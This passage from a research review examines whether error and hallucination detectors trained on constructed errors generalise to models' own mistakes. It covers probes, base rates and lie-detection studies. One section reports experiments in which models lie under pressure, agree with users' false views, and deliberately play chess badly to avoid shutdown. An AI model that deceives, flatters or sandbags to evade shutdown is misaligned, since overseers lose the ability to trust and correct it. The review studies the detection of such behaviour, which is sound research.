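On the dialogue and restaurant tasks, probes trained on the model's own errors did well when tested on edits (0.90 and 0.94), but when probes trained on edits were tested on the model's own errors, they did no better than flagging everything. This suggests that the edits were easier to detect, at least on those tasks.

The way the restaurant set was made could explain why. The program changed anywhere from one attribute to all but one, with each number equally likely, so it changed half of them on average. A description of a restaurant with six attributes might conflict with its source in about three places, while a model's own error can be a single unsupported phrase, such as "high prices".

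What counts as an error may also differ between the two sets. People wrote the descriptions used as right answers in the edited set. If some of them called a restaurant expensive because meals cost more than £30, the edit-trained probe would have learned to accept the kind of inference that annotators marked as a hallucination in Llama's answers.

CH-Wang and colleagues also trained probes on the model's own errors in one task and tested them on another, using equal amounts of training data. These probes did at best about as well as probes trained on edited text from the test task. On news, the probes trained on dialogue and restaurants scored 0.67 and 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the probe trained on edited news. On restaurants, the probe trained on dialogue scored 0.71, the same as the one trained on edits, but the probe trained on news scored only 0.06, so it can have caught hardly any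 of the errors.

These comparisons are rough because the cross-task probes had less training data, but they fit Goyal and Durrett's finding that real errors from one summarization dataset were a poor substitute for edits from another. A developer who wants to detect errors in restaurant descriptions should collect errors from such descriptions.

### How the mix of errors changes the score

A detector can also get different scores on two error sets because one contains more of the errors that it finds easy. If *w*ᵢ is the share of errors that belong to type *i*, and *R*ᵢ is the detector's recall on that type, its overall recall is

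*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that errors that added information were easier to detect than errors that contradicted the source, at every layer of the model. Suppose a detector catches 95% of additions and 60% of contradictions. If 80% of the errors are additions, its recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If only 20% are additions, its recall is 0.67, even though it detects each type of error as well as before.

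The mix of error types can differ substantially between inserted and real errors. In Mishra and colleagues' data, entity errors made up about 15% of the inserted errors but 48.3% of the real ones. A detector that caught 60% of entity errors and 95% of all others would have a recall of about 0.90 on the inserted errors and 0.78 on the real ones.

The same problem affects AUROC, which people often choose because it doesn't depend on the base rate. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each error type, weighted by that type's share of the errors. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 for additions and 0.70 for contradictions, its overall AUROC is 0.90 when 80% of the errors are additions and 20% are contradictions, and 0.75 when those shares are reversed.

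A researcher who knows the detector's recall on each type of error, and how common each type is in use, can recalculate the overall recall. This corrects only for the mix of types, and it assumes that a constructed error of a given type is as hard to detect as a real one. The restaurant descriptions show how this assumption can fail, since a description with three wrong attributes and one with a single wrong attribute could both count as entity errors. The calculation also can't include a type of error that the constructed set leaves out.

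### When errors are rare

The mix of errors affects recall. Precision depends much more on how common errors are. If a detector has recall *r* and falsely flags a share *f* of right answers, its precision is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the base rate. Constructed error sets usually have a base rate near 50%, because whoever makes them can produce as many wrong answers as right ones. In use, errors can be far rarer.

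The detector from *HalluPeer* learned from inserted errors. In 1,161 real peer reviews, it caught all 20 errors that experts had found, but it also flagged 252 of the 1,141 reviews that contained no error, so its published false positive rate of 22.1% refers to whole reviews. Of its 272 flags, 20 were correct, a precision of 7.4%.

A separate check gave a similar result. The researchers ran their detector on 13,803 reviews, and experts inspected 200 consecutive flagged cases and confirmed 11 (5.5%).

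The same detector had a precision of 87% on inserted errors. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, as the middle row of this table shows. That row gives the precision the detector would have if it performed as it did on inserted errors, but errors were as rare as in the real reviews.

| Test | Reviews with an error | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | 50% | 85% | 13% | 87% |
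| Inserted errors, if they were rare | 1.7% | 85% | 13% | 10% |
| Real errors | 1.7% | 100% | 22.1% | 7% |

(The base rate and false positive rate in the first row follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.)

The higher false positive rate on real reviews lowered precision a little more. Some false positives occurred when reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the paper under review and the detector attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer. The constructed set probably had fewer difficult cases like this, because its makers started only from reviews whose main points agreed with the summary review written for the final decision.

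The real errors seem to have been easier to find than the inserted ones. Qwen3-32B, prompted but not trained for the task, caught 61% of the reviews with inserted errors and 19 of the 20 with real ones. The restaurant descriptions showed the opposite pattern, so we can't assume that a score on constructed errors is always too high. However, twenty errors are a small sample, and the experts may have missed subtle errors that a detector would also have found harder.

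Whether a precision of 7% is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged reviews. An editor who checks them all reads 272 reviews instead of 1,161 and still finds every known error. If the system sent each flagged reviewer an automatic warning, more than 90% of the warnings would be mistaken. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8%, even with perfect recall.

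Claude Opus 4.7, a strong general-purpose model with no special training for the task, came much closer to this. It found 17 of the 20 errors with only three false alarms, a precision of 85%. Results on inserted errors wouldn't have made prompting a general-purpose model look promising. When GPT-5.2 was prompted to say whether a whole review contained an inserted error, its F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.67 for flagging every review.

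### Constructed errors that track real ones

The best evidence that constructed errors can give realistic scores comes from another field, data cleaning. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes in data tables, such as missing values and wrong dates. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on labeled errors from 12 real datasets to generate similar ones. The resulting system, TableEG, can replace the film title "Forrest Gump" with "The Truman Show". An older rule-based program might change it to "Forrest GumX", which hardly anyone would type.

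They then ran three error detectors (Raha, Holistic and Horizon) on tables with TableEG's errors and on the same tables with real errors. Each cell below gives the F1 on generated errors, then the F1 on real ones. Each F1 is an average over types of error, weighted by how common each type is.

| Table | Raha | Holistic | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
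| Movie | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Company | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Marketing | 0.59 / 0.36 | did not finish | 0.06 / 0.08 |

In eight of the 11 comparisons, the detector's scores on generated and real errors are within 0.07 of each other. The detectors also rank in the same order on both kinds of error in all four tables, so someone who used TableEG's generated errors to choose a detector would have picked the one that scores best on real errors.

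Part of this agreement comes from four of the 11 comparisons, in which the detector found almost no errors in either version. Similar F1 scores can also hide large differences in recall. On the Company table, Horizon caught 83% of the generated errors but 36% of the real ones. The scores themselves differed on the Marketing table, where Raha scored 0.59 on the generated errors and 0.36 on the real ones.

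At least one of Raha's published scores on real Flight errors must also be wrong. The paper reports a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.94, which would make F1 at least 0.84, but it gives F1 as 0.81.

TableEG's realism seems to come from its training on real errors. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each method's changes resembled real ones, on a scale where 100% means the changes point in the same direction in a model's activations. TableEG averaged 77.8%, compared with 50.5% for GPT-3.5, which had no such training, and 49.4% for the rule-based program. The activations came from TableEG, so this measure might favor its errors. But TableEG also did better on the distribution of errors across columns, which doesn't depend on activations.

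Developers therefore still have to collect real errors to use this method, although they may be able to collect them once and generate more for new tables. It's also unclear whether the method would work for language models' mistakes. People and software tend to make the same kinds of mistakes in tables year after year, whereas a new model may not make the same mistakes as the model it replaces.

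### Can a detector learn from another model's errors?

If another model's mistakes were good enough, developers would have less need to construct errors or label their own model's answers. Deng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one model's activations did no better than chance on another's. This rules out reusing the classifier, but a developer can still reuse the labeled text.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They induced errors by asking models for long answers about topics such as court cases and famous people, with as many specific details as possible, which makes invented details more likely. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web to check entities such as names, dates and citations in each answer, and the researchers trained probes on its labels.

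They found that labeled answers from one model could train good probes on other models, and that a probe on one model could detect hallucinated entities in another model's text. The probe's model processes that text by forced decoding, so the probe still reads activations from the model it was trained on.

CH-Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2023. When they ran Llama 2 13B's answers through the 7B and 70B versions and trained probes on those models, the new probes did about as well as the originals.

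Another model's mistakes are not the reading model's own errors, but a model still made them while trying to answer, rather than an editor making them up. They include the usual invented dates and misremembered names. Obeso and colleagues take their probes' transfer to other models' text as a sign that the probes capture something fundamental about hallucination. A simpler explanation is that models trained on similar text lack many of the same facts. If one model invents the date of an obscure court case, another probably lacks the correct date too. If this explanation is right, a probe should do worse when the reading model has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the text.

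The probes also transferred between tasks better than those of CH-Wang and colleagues. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short quiz answers, and they could detect wrong answers to math problems even though they were trained only on entities. Transfer from short answers to long ones was worse. Probes trained on short answers did not perform as well on long answers as probes trained on long ones.

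On Llama 3.3 70B's long answers, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also fine-tuned small parts of the model had 0.90. Semantic entropy adapted for long answers had 0.71.

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels by inserting known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and falsely flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If Claude made random mistakes at these rates when labeling the models' own answers, even a perfect detector scored against those labels would have an AUROC of no more than about 0.82.

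The probes did better than that. Either Claude labeled real answers more accurately than edited passages, or the probes learned to repeat some of its mistakes. A person who checked 50 entities from real answers agreed with Claude on 84% of them, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the probes may have shared the errors in the other 16%. An estimate of a judge's accuracy can depend on the choice of error set, just as a detector's score can.

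### Training on a model's own lies

A detector may not work on new kinds of error even if its training errors came from the right model. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, in which Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on models' own lies.

A model that says the Java Trench is in the Pacific is mistaken if it has the fact wrong, but lying if it knows the trench is in the Indian Ocean. A lie detector therefore has to recognize that the model is contradicting what it believes, and a model that is honestly mistaken may show no such conflict. The study's results can't be applied directly to mistakes, but the study tests the same idea, that detectors will generalize if researchers train them on text the model really produced.

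Earlier lie detectors had generalized badly, and one suspected reason was that they had been trained on lies the model under study hadn't told. To test this, Hopkins and colleagues built 12 settings that tempt a model to lie. They asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked again under pressure, for example by telling the model to protect a client's reputation. If the two answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged whether the model had lied. In other settings, models pretended to be bad at chess to avoid being shut down, or agreed with a user's false opinion. The dataset has about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families.

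The researchers then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on both halves, with equal numbers of lies and truthful answers. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than the model scored without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor a more varied mix of lies closed the gap.

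The detectors seem to have learned features specific to each setting. Training on one kind of claimed inability, in a task with ASCII text, helped them detect a model deliberately playing chess badly. Training on lies about facts didn't help them detect lies told while playing a role. Detectors trained on other types of lie could hardly detect deliberate underperformance.

Some responses labeled as lies may not have been lies. GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% for cases in which a model judged statements more kindly if they were presented as its own. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a model playing a company spokesperson might hold different beliefs while in that role, and that a model may have no access to the real reason for its answer. Random label errors alone probably don't explain the gap, since the detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types with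 labels from the same process. But labeling biases that differ between types could contribute, because a detector could learn a bias from one type that doesn't apply to another.

The study shows that training a detector on a model's own outputs isn't enough to make it generalize, but it doesn't establish whether those outputs work better than constructed ones. Testing that would require a second detector, trained on a matched set of lies written on request and tested on the same new types. The detectors also came from one family of models and one fine-tuning method, so other methods, including probes, might generalize better.

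Larger models often did better than the fine-tuned detectors, even without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about its own transcripts. But those transcripts contained Qwen's lies, not Gemma's, so some of its advantage could come from an easier test.

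## Does a model know when it is wrong, and does the answer depend on the errors chosen?

Saying that a language model "knows" when it is wrong can mean that its activations differ when it reads true and false statements, or that they reveal its own mistakes as it makes them. Suppose a probe on Mistral's activations flags "The Java Trench is part of the Pacific Ocean" as false when Mistral reads that sentence. The activations then carry some information about where the trench is. But the probe might still miss the error when Mistral itself answers "Pacific Ocean", because whatever led Mistral to that answer may also have changed its activations.

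Researchers can use constructed errors to test what happens when a model reads falsehoods. They can pick facts that the model has almost certainly learned and pair each true statement with a false one of the same form. But the model rarely gets such facts wrong itself, so testing whether activations reveal its mistakes requires errors from its own outputs.

### Reading true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs to represent whether a sentence is true in order to continue it well. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, is likely to call it a misconception. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For five topics, they made the false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, so hydrogen's atomic number became 34 instead of 1. ChatGPT wrote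 the statements for the sixth topic, scientific facts, and two people checked them.

"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" describes a small neural network trained on a language model's activations for true and false statements about five topics, then tested on a sixth. With OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022, the best layer gave an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 81% for cities and companies but only 61% for animals, even though one of the false animal statements was as obviously wrong as a whale that digs for termites. With Llama 2 7B, the average was 83%. The paper also reports good results on sentences that a model had generated, half of them true, but the classifier was trained on constructed statements.

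Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes and a second method that needs only pairs of contradictory statements, without labels. The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Both methods failed to generalize in basic ways. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". This may be because a probe can learn that "Paris" and "France" go together, which helps with "Paris is in France" but leads to the wrong answer for "Paris is not in France".

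Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if models have beliefs. One difficulty is that true statements tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify, so a probe that separates them from false ones may be detecting either property instead of truth.

### Separating truth from probability

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their error sets to deal with the problem of negation. They used short statements that Llama 2 models were very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and negated some of them. For statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability Llama 2 70B gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63. A probe that only recognized probable text would therefore do badly on the negated statements.

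Their simplest probe uses the average activations for true statements, *μ*⁺, and for false ones, *μ*⁻. It scores a new statement with activations *x* as

*p*(*x*) = *σ*((*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻) · *x*),

where *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes generalized less well on the 7B model.

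Marks and Tegmark then shifted the model's activations along the direction from *μ*⁻ to *μ*⁺ to see whether the model would treat false statements as true. The model normally favored the label "TRUE" over "FALSE" more strongly for true statements than for false ones, and they measured how much of this gap the shift closed. With a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations, the shift closed 85% of the gap in the 13B model. The reverse shift, which made true statements look false, closed 97%.

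This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. A direction learned from probable and improbable text that stated no facts also closed 70% of the gap. The test used un-negated statements about Spanish words, for which truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so it couldn't separate the two well.

Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude correct question answering from their definition of truth, so their study doesn't address mistakes in answering questions. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief. This distinction matters most for popular misconceptions, which may be among a model's own mistakes.

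### Probing a model's own answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on models' own answers. They tested two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. The models answered freely at temperature 0. The researchers left out refusals and, for most datasets, labeled an answer right if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative.

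They found that how well the probe works depends on where it reads the activations. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", it works best at the end of "Hartford" rather than the end of the reply. The table shows AUROCs for the instruction-tuned models. Winobias asks which person a pronoun refers to. The last row uses no probe, only the lowest logit, or raw score, that the model gave to any token of the exact answer.

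| Signal | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, end of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

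These models' activations contain information that predicts their mistakes, but much of it is available before the model answers, when a probe can only estimate whether the model will get the question right. For Llama on TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 before the answer and only 0.83 after it.

Orgad and colleagues' method of locating the exact answers could also have helped the probes. For open-ended questions, a program found right answers by searching for the reference answer, but a language model picked out the wrong ones. If the language model tended to choose longer phrases, a probe could learn to detect that. The effect may well be small, and a researcher could avoid it by having a model pick out every answer.

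A separate experiment gives better evidence that the probes respond to the answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept the one that the probe rated most likely to be right. Recognizing hard questions doesn't help with this choice, because all 30 answers are to the same question. Choosing answers this way improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. It made little difference on questions that the model usually answered correctly, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model was usually wrong or didn't clearly favor any one answer.

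The largest gains, of 30 to 40 points, are partly due to how the groups were defined. If 24 of 30 samples give the same wrong answer and six give the right one, picking the most common answer always fails, while picking a sample at random succeeds 20% of the time. The improvement over all questions is therefore more informative than the gains within these groups.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. Azaria and Mitchell offer one possible explanation, which is that a model writes one token at a time and can't take a token back. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and in 2023 GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false.

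### One truth signal or many?

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, partly because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, in case the signal had reversed. The lowest-logit method, which needs no training, usually did about as well. The probes outperformed it mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one.

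This seems to conflict with the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words, but both results could be right. A model might process short statements about familiar facts in a similar way whatever the topic, yet make mistakes in arithmetic and trivia for different reasons. Model size, and not just the choice of error set, could also explain the difference. Orgad and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalized better in larger models.

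### Ignorance and errors despite knowledge

A model can answer wrongly because it never learned the fact or because it failed to use what it had learned. Simhi and colleagues separated these cases by asking each question several times:

1. They gave the model three worked examples and the question, then recorded its most likely answer and five samples at temperature 0.5.
2. If all six answers contained the expected one, they counted the question as known. If none did, they counted it as an error of ignorance. They dropped the questions in between, which made up about 5% of those they checked.
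3. They asked the known questions again with a different prompt. Any wrong answers were now errors despite knowledge.

The test is reasonable, but it will misclassify some questions because it uses only six answers. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all five samples will be right 59% of the time, so some "known" questions are ones it occasionally gets wrong. All five samples will be wrong equally often if the model answers correctly only 10% of the time. But changing the number of samples, the temperature and other settings left about 93% of the classifications unchanged on average.

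The new prompts included a request to be truthful and, at the other extreme, three worked examples with false answers, such as "Berlin" for the capital of France. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 got known questions wrong with these prompts. Each range covers the three models.

| New prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Request to be truthful and exact | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
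| Request in the voice of a character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Story about a weak student, with typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three worked examples with false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Models wrongly answer 4% to 24% of the questions whose answers they know, depending on the prompt and the dataset. Some of the errors under the milder prompts may not be real, because Simhi and colleagues looked for an exact match to the correct answer within the first five tokens of the model's response. They would have marked a right answer wrong if a new prompt made the model start with "The answer to that is".

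Ignorance still caused most of the errors. Mistral failed the knowledge test on 7,650 TriviaQA questions. When a character asked the questions, it got 918 wrong despite knowing the answers, and after the false examples it got 2,841 wrong in this way. If it also got the 7,650 unknown questions wrong under both prompts, ignorance accounts for 89% of its errors in the first case and 73% in the second.

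Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors despite knowledge, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors of ignorance. The difference isn't surprising, because the model answers the known questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, so almost any change to a prompt that misled it might bring back some right answers. Even when the original prompt already asked for truthful answers, repeating the request in other words fixed 17% to 34% of the errors. Comparing these results with the effect of a meaningless extra sentence would show how much of the improvement comes from the instruction itself.

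Suppose a researcher now feeds Mistral "Pacific Ocean" as the answer to the Java Trench question, which it normally gets right. The activations then show how Mistral processes a statement that conflicts with what it has learned. They don't show an error of ignorance, because Mistral has learned the answer, or an error despite knowledge, because the researcher supplied the wrong answer. A detector could have a high AUROC on such distractors and still miss both kinds of mistake.

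If the model has never learned the fact, its activations may not mark either answer as true, but a probe with only two outputs still outputs one of them. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes. Simhi and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate right answers, errors made from ignorance and errors made despite knowing the answer. These were 60% to 70% accurate after the false worked examples and about 50% with the other prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations contain some information about why a model erred, but not enough to diagnose individual answers reliably.

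### Generic and model-specific error sets

Simhi and colleagues trained some probes on errors a model made despite knowing the right answer, and others on a generic set of plausible wrong answers that Mistral wrote on request. They tested both on errors of the first kind. The probes trained on the generic set were always less accurate, even when they were used on the activations of Mistral, which had written the wrong answers itself.

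The comparison somewhat favors the model-specific probes, because their training and test errors came from the same procedure. They could also learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, which the generic probes couldn't do because each question in their training set has both a right and a wrong answer. This could explain why the model-specific probes predicted errors from the question alone, while the generic ones did no better than chance. Still, a probe meant to detect a model's mistakes needs training errors that resemble them, and the requested falsehoods evidently didn't resemble them enough.

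Errors also varied a lot between models. Simhi and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of questions in both models' sets by the number in either. The sets of TriviaQA questions that two models knew had an overlap of about 0.8. Among questions that both models knew, the sets they still got wrong had an overlap of only 0.1 to 0.36 across the two datasets. An error set from one model therefore leaves out most of another model's errors of this kind. Changing the prompt also changed which questions a model got wrong, although probes transferred fairly well between prompts. A probe trained on errors made after false examples was only about five percentage points less accurate on errors from the weak-student story than a probe trained on those errors.

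### Errors that a model repeats every time

Some mistakes are hard to detect because the model makes them consistently. To isolate these, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took each question that a model answered wrongly at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more answers to it at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning and inconsistent otherwise.

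They then built two error sets for each model and dataset, one for each kind of error, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.42 |
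| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.19 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.12 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.10 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.14 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because a self-consistent error gets the lowest possible score, zero. The detector ties it with right answers that are equally consistent and ranks it below all the others. If 90% of right answers are fully consistent, the AUROC is 0.45. (The few values above 0.5 may be due to the detector's use of ten samples instead of 15.)

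The results for probes are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that probes will fail on them. Probes still did much better than chance on these errors, but they had been trained on them. A probe trained on a typical mix of errors might do worse. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained probes to predict what kind of error a model would make. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it usually repeated the same wrong answer.

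One possible reason is that a firmly learned mistake looks like a firmly learned fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which used facts from Wikidata, concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. If so, a probe could detect guesses but not false beliefs that the model recalls as easily as true ones.

Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. For example, a small model might make 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, while a large model makes 100 of each. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent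 ones would then score 0.81 overall on the small model and 0.68 on the large one.

Wrong reference answers could account for some of this trend. If 100 references in a dataset are wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answers to those questions will seem to make 100 self-consistent errors, and a better model won't reduce that number. Tan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and a manual review found only one of 300 labels to be wrong, but such a review can miss wrong references.

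### Does the model have special access to its mistakes?

A probe's success doesn't show that a model has information about its mistakes that other models lack. Tan and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5 7B's answers through other models by forced decoding and trained probes on the activations. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, a probe on its own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models had AUROCs of about 0.81, and a probe on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.87. When the researchers combined the Qwen2.5 7B probe with one on Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination gave the 7B probe no weight.

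Different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors, so a second model is useful for catching them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. But the small models' results suggest that much of what the original probe detected was available to any model that read the question and answer.

A probe that seemed to detect truth can also fail when the context changes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers followed the same role-play instructions. One of the researchers, Lennart Bürger, also worked on *Truth is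 Universal* (2024), which presented a method for robust lie detection. A probe that detected false statements in general should have flagged the characters' falsehoods, even though they differ from ordinary mistakes because the prompt asked for a character who would say them.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found a similar gap with lies. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, four detectors were better at detecting lies induced by prompts when the model was more capable. But all the detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. A probe therefore won't necessarily work on a new kind of falsehood just because the model is larger.

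### Which versions of "the model knows" survive?

In larger models, probes on the activations can distinguish true from false statements about simple facts the model has learned. Constructed errors are the right test of this claim, so it doesn't depend on the model's own mistakes. But the probes may be responding to what people commonly believe, and this result doesn't show whether they would detect the model's own mistakes.

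Studies of models' own errors still support a narrower claim. When a model sometimes answers a question correctly and sometimes wrongly, a probe trained on its activations often picks out the right answer. The best evidence is the experiment that chose among 30 answers to the same question, though it used models that are now old and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Such a model can reasonably be said to "know" better than its answer suggests, at least on the kind of task the probe was trained on.

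The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that a model knows whenever it is wrong. For errors of ignorance, which are most of the errors in Simhi and colleagues' data, the model has no right answer to compare with its own. Its activations may still show that it is guessing, which is useful for deciding when to check an answer. But if a model has never learned the date of a battle, this signal would be the same for a lucky guess as for a wrong one. For self-consistent errors, even this signal may be absent. Probes detect many of these errors, but they work almost as well on smaller models' activations, so this is weak evidence that the model itself knows it is wrong.

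## Are mistakes planted in reasoning and code like the ones models make?

A proof, a program or an agent's sequence of actions can go wrong at any of dozens of steps. To measure a detector's recall, a researcher has to know where the errors are, but an expert who looks for them may miss some. Planting an error in a correct solution avoids this problem, because whoever planted it knows its location and type.

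A planted error can still look quite unlike a model's own. The table illustrates this with the problem "Anna has 24 stickers. She gives a third of them to Ben, then a quarter of what is left to Cara. How many does she have now?" It shows a correct solution, a copy with a planted off-by-one error, and a solution from an imaginary model that misreads the problem and gives Cara a quarter of the original 24.

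| Step | Correct | Planted error | Misread problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's share | 24 ÷ 3 = 8 | 24 ÷ 3 = 9 | 24 ÷ 3 = 8 |
| Left after Ben | 24 − 8 = 16 | 24 − 9 = 15 | 24 − 8 = 16 |
| Cara's share | 16 ÷ 4 = 4 | 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 |
| Left after Cara | 16 − 4 = 12 | 15 − 3.75 = 11.25 | 16 − 6 = 10 |

A calculator would catch the planted error in the first line, and the final answer of 11.25 stickers is another clue. The misreading contains no false equation and ends in a plausible whole number. A detector that only checked arithmetic would find every planted error of this kind and miss every misreading.

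### Two ways to label steps in math solutions

ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, contains 3,400 language-model solutions to math problems, many of them at competition level. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each faulty solution. A detector has to name that step or report that all the steps are correct.

PRMBench, by Song and colleagues, instead starts from correct solutions, which GPT-4o altered to introduce chosen kinds of error, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition. It covers 6,216 problems and labels every step.

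ProcessBench contains misreadings in the proportion its models produced them, but those models are from 2024, and newer ones may fail differently. PRMBench can include many examples of a rare error, but only if that kind of error is on its list.

If detectors ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, that would be some evidence that planted errors are good enough for choosing a detector. A different order would be hard to interpret, because the benchmarks also differ in their problems and in the detector's task. A cleaner test would be to plant errors in solutions to the same problems that the models got wrong, then run the same detectors on the planted errors and the models' own.

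### Correcting planted errors and one's own

Planted errors can also show whether a model corrects itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong step either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then checked whether the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" compares the two success rates:

blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is in the model's answer) / (success when it is in the user's message).

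For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of the same errors in its own answers has a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

The errors came from three sets. The first has trivial questions with obviously wrong answers, and the second has grade-school math solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted errors. The third has real errors that a language model made in its own solutions, but the models under test didn't make them, so for those models they are still constructed errors.

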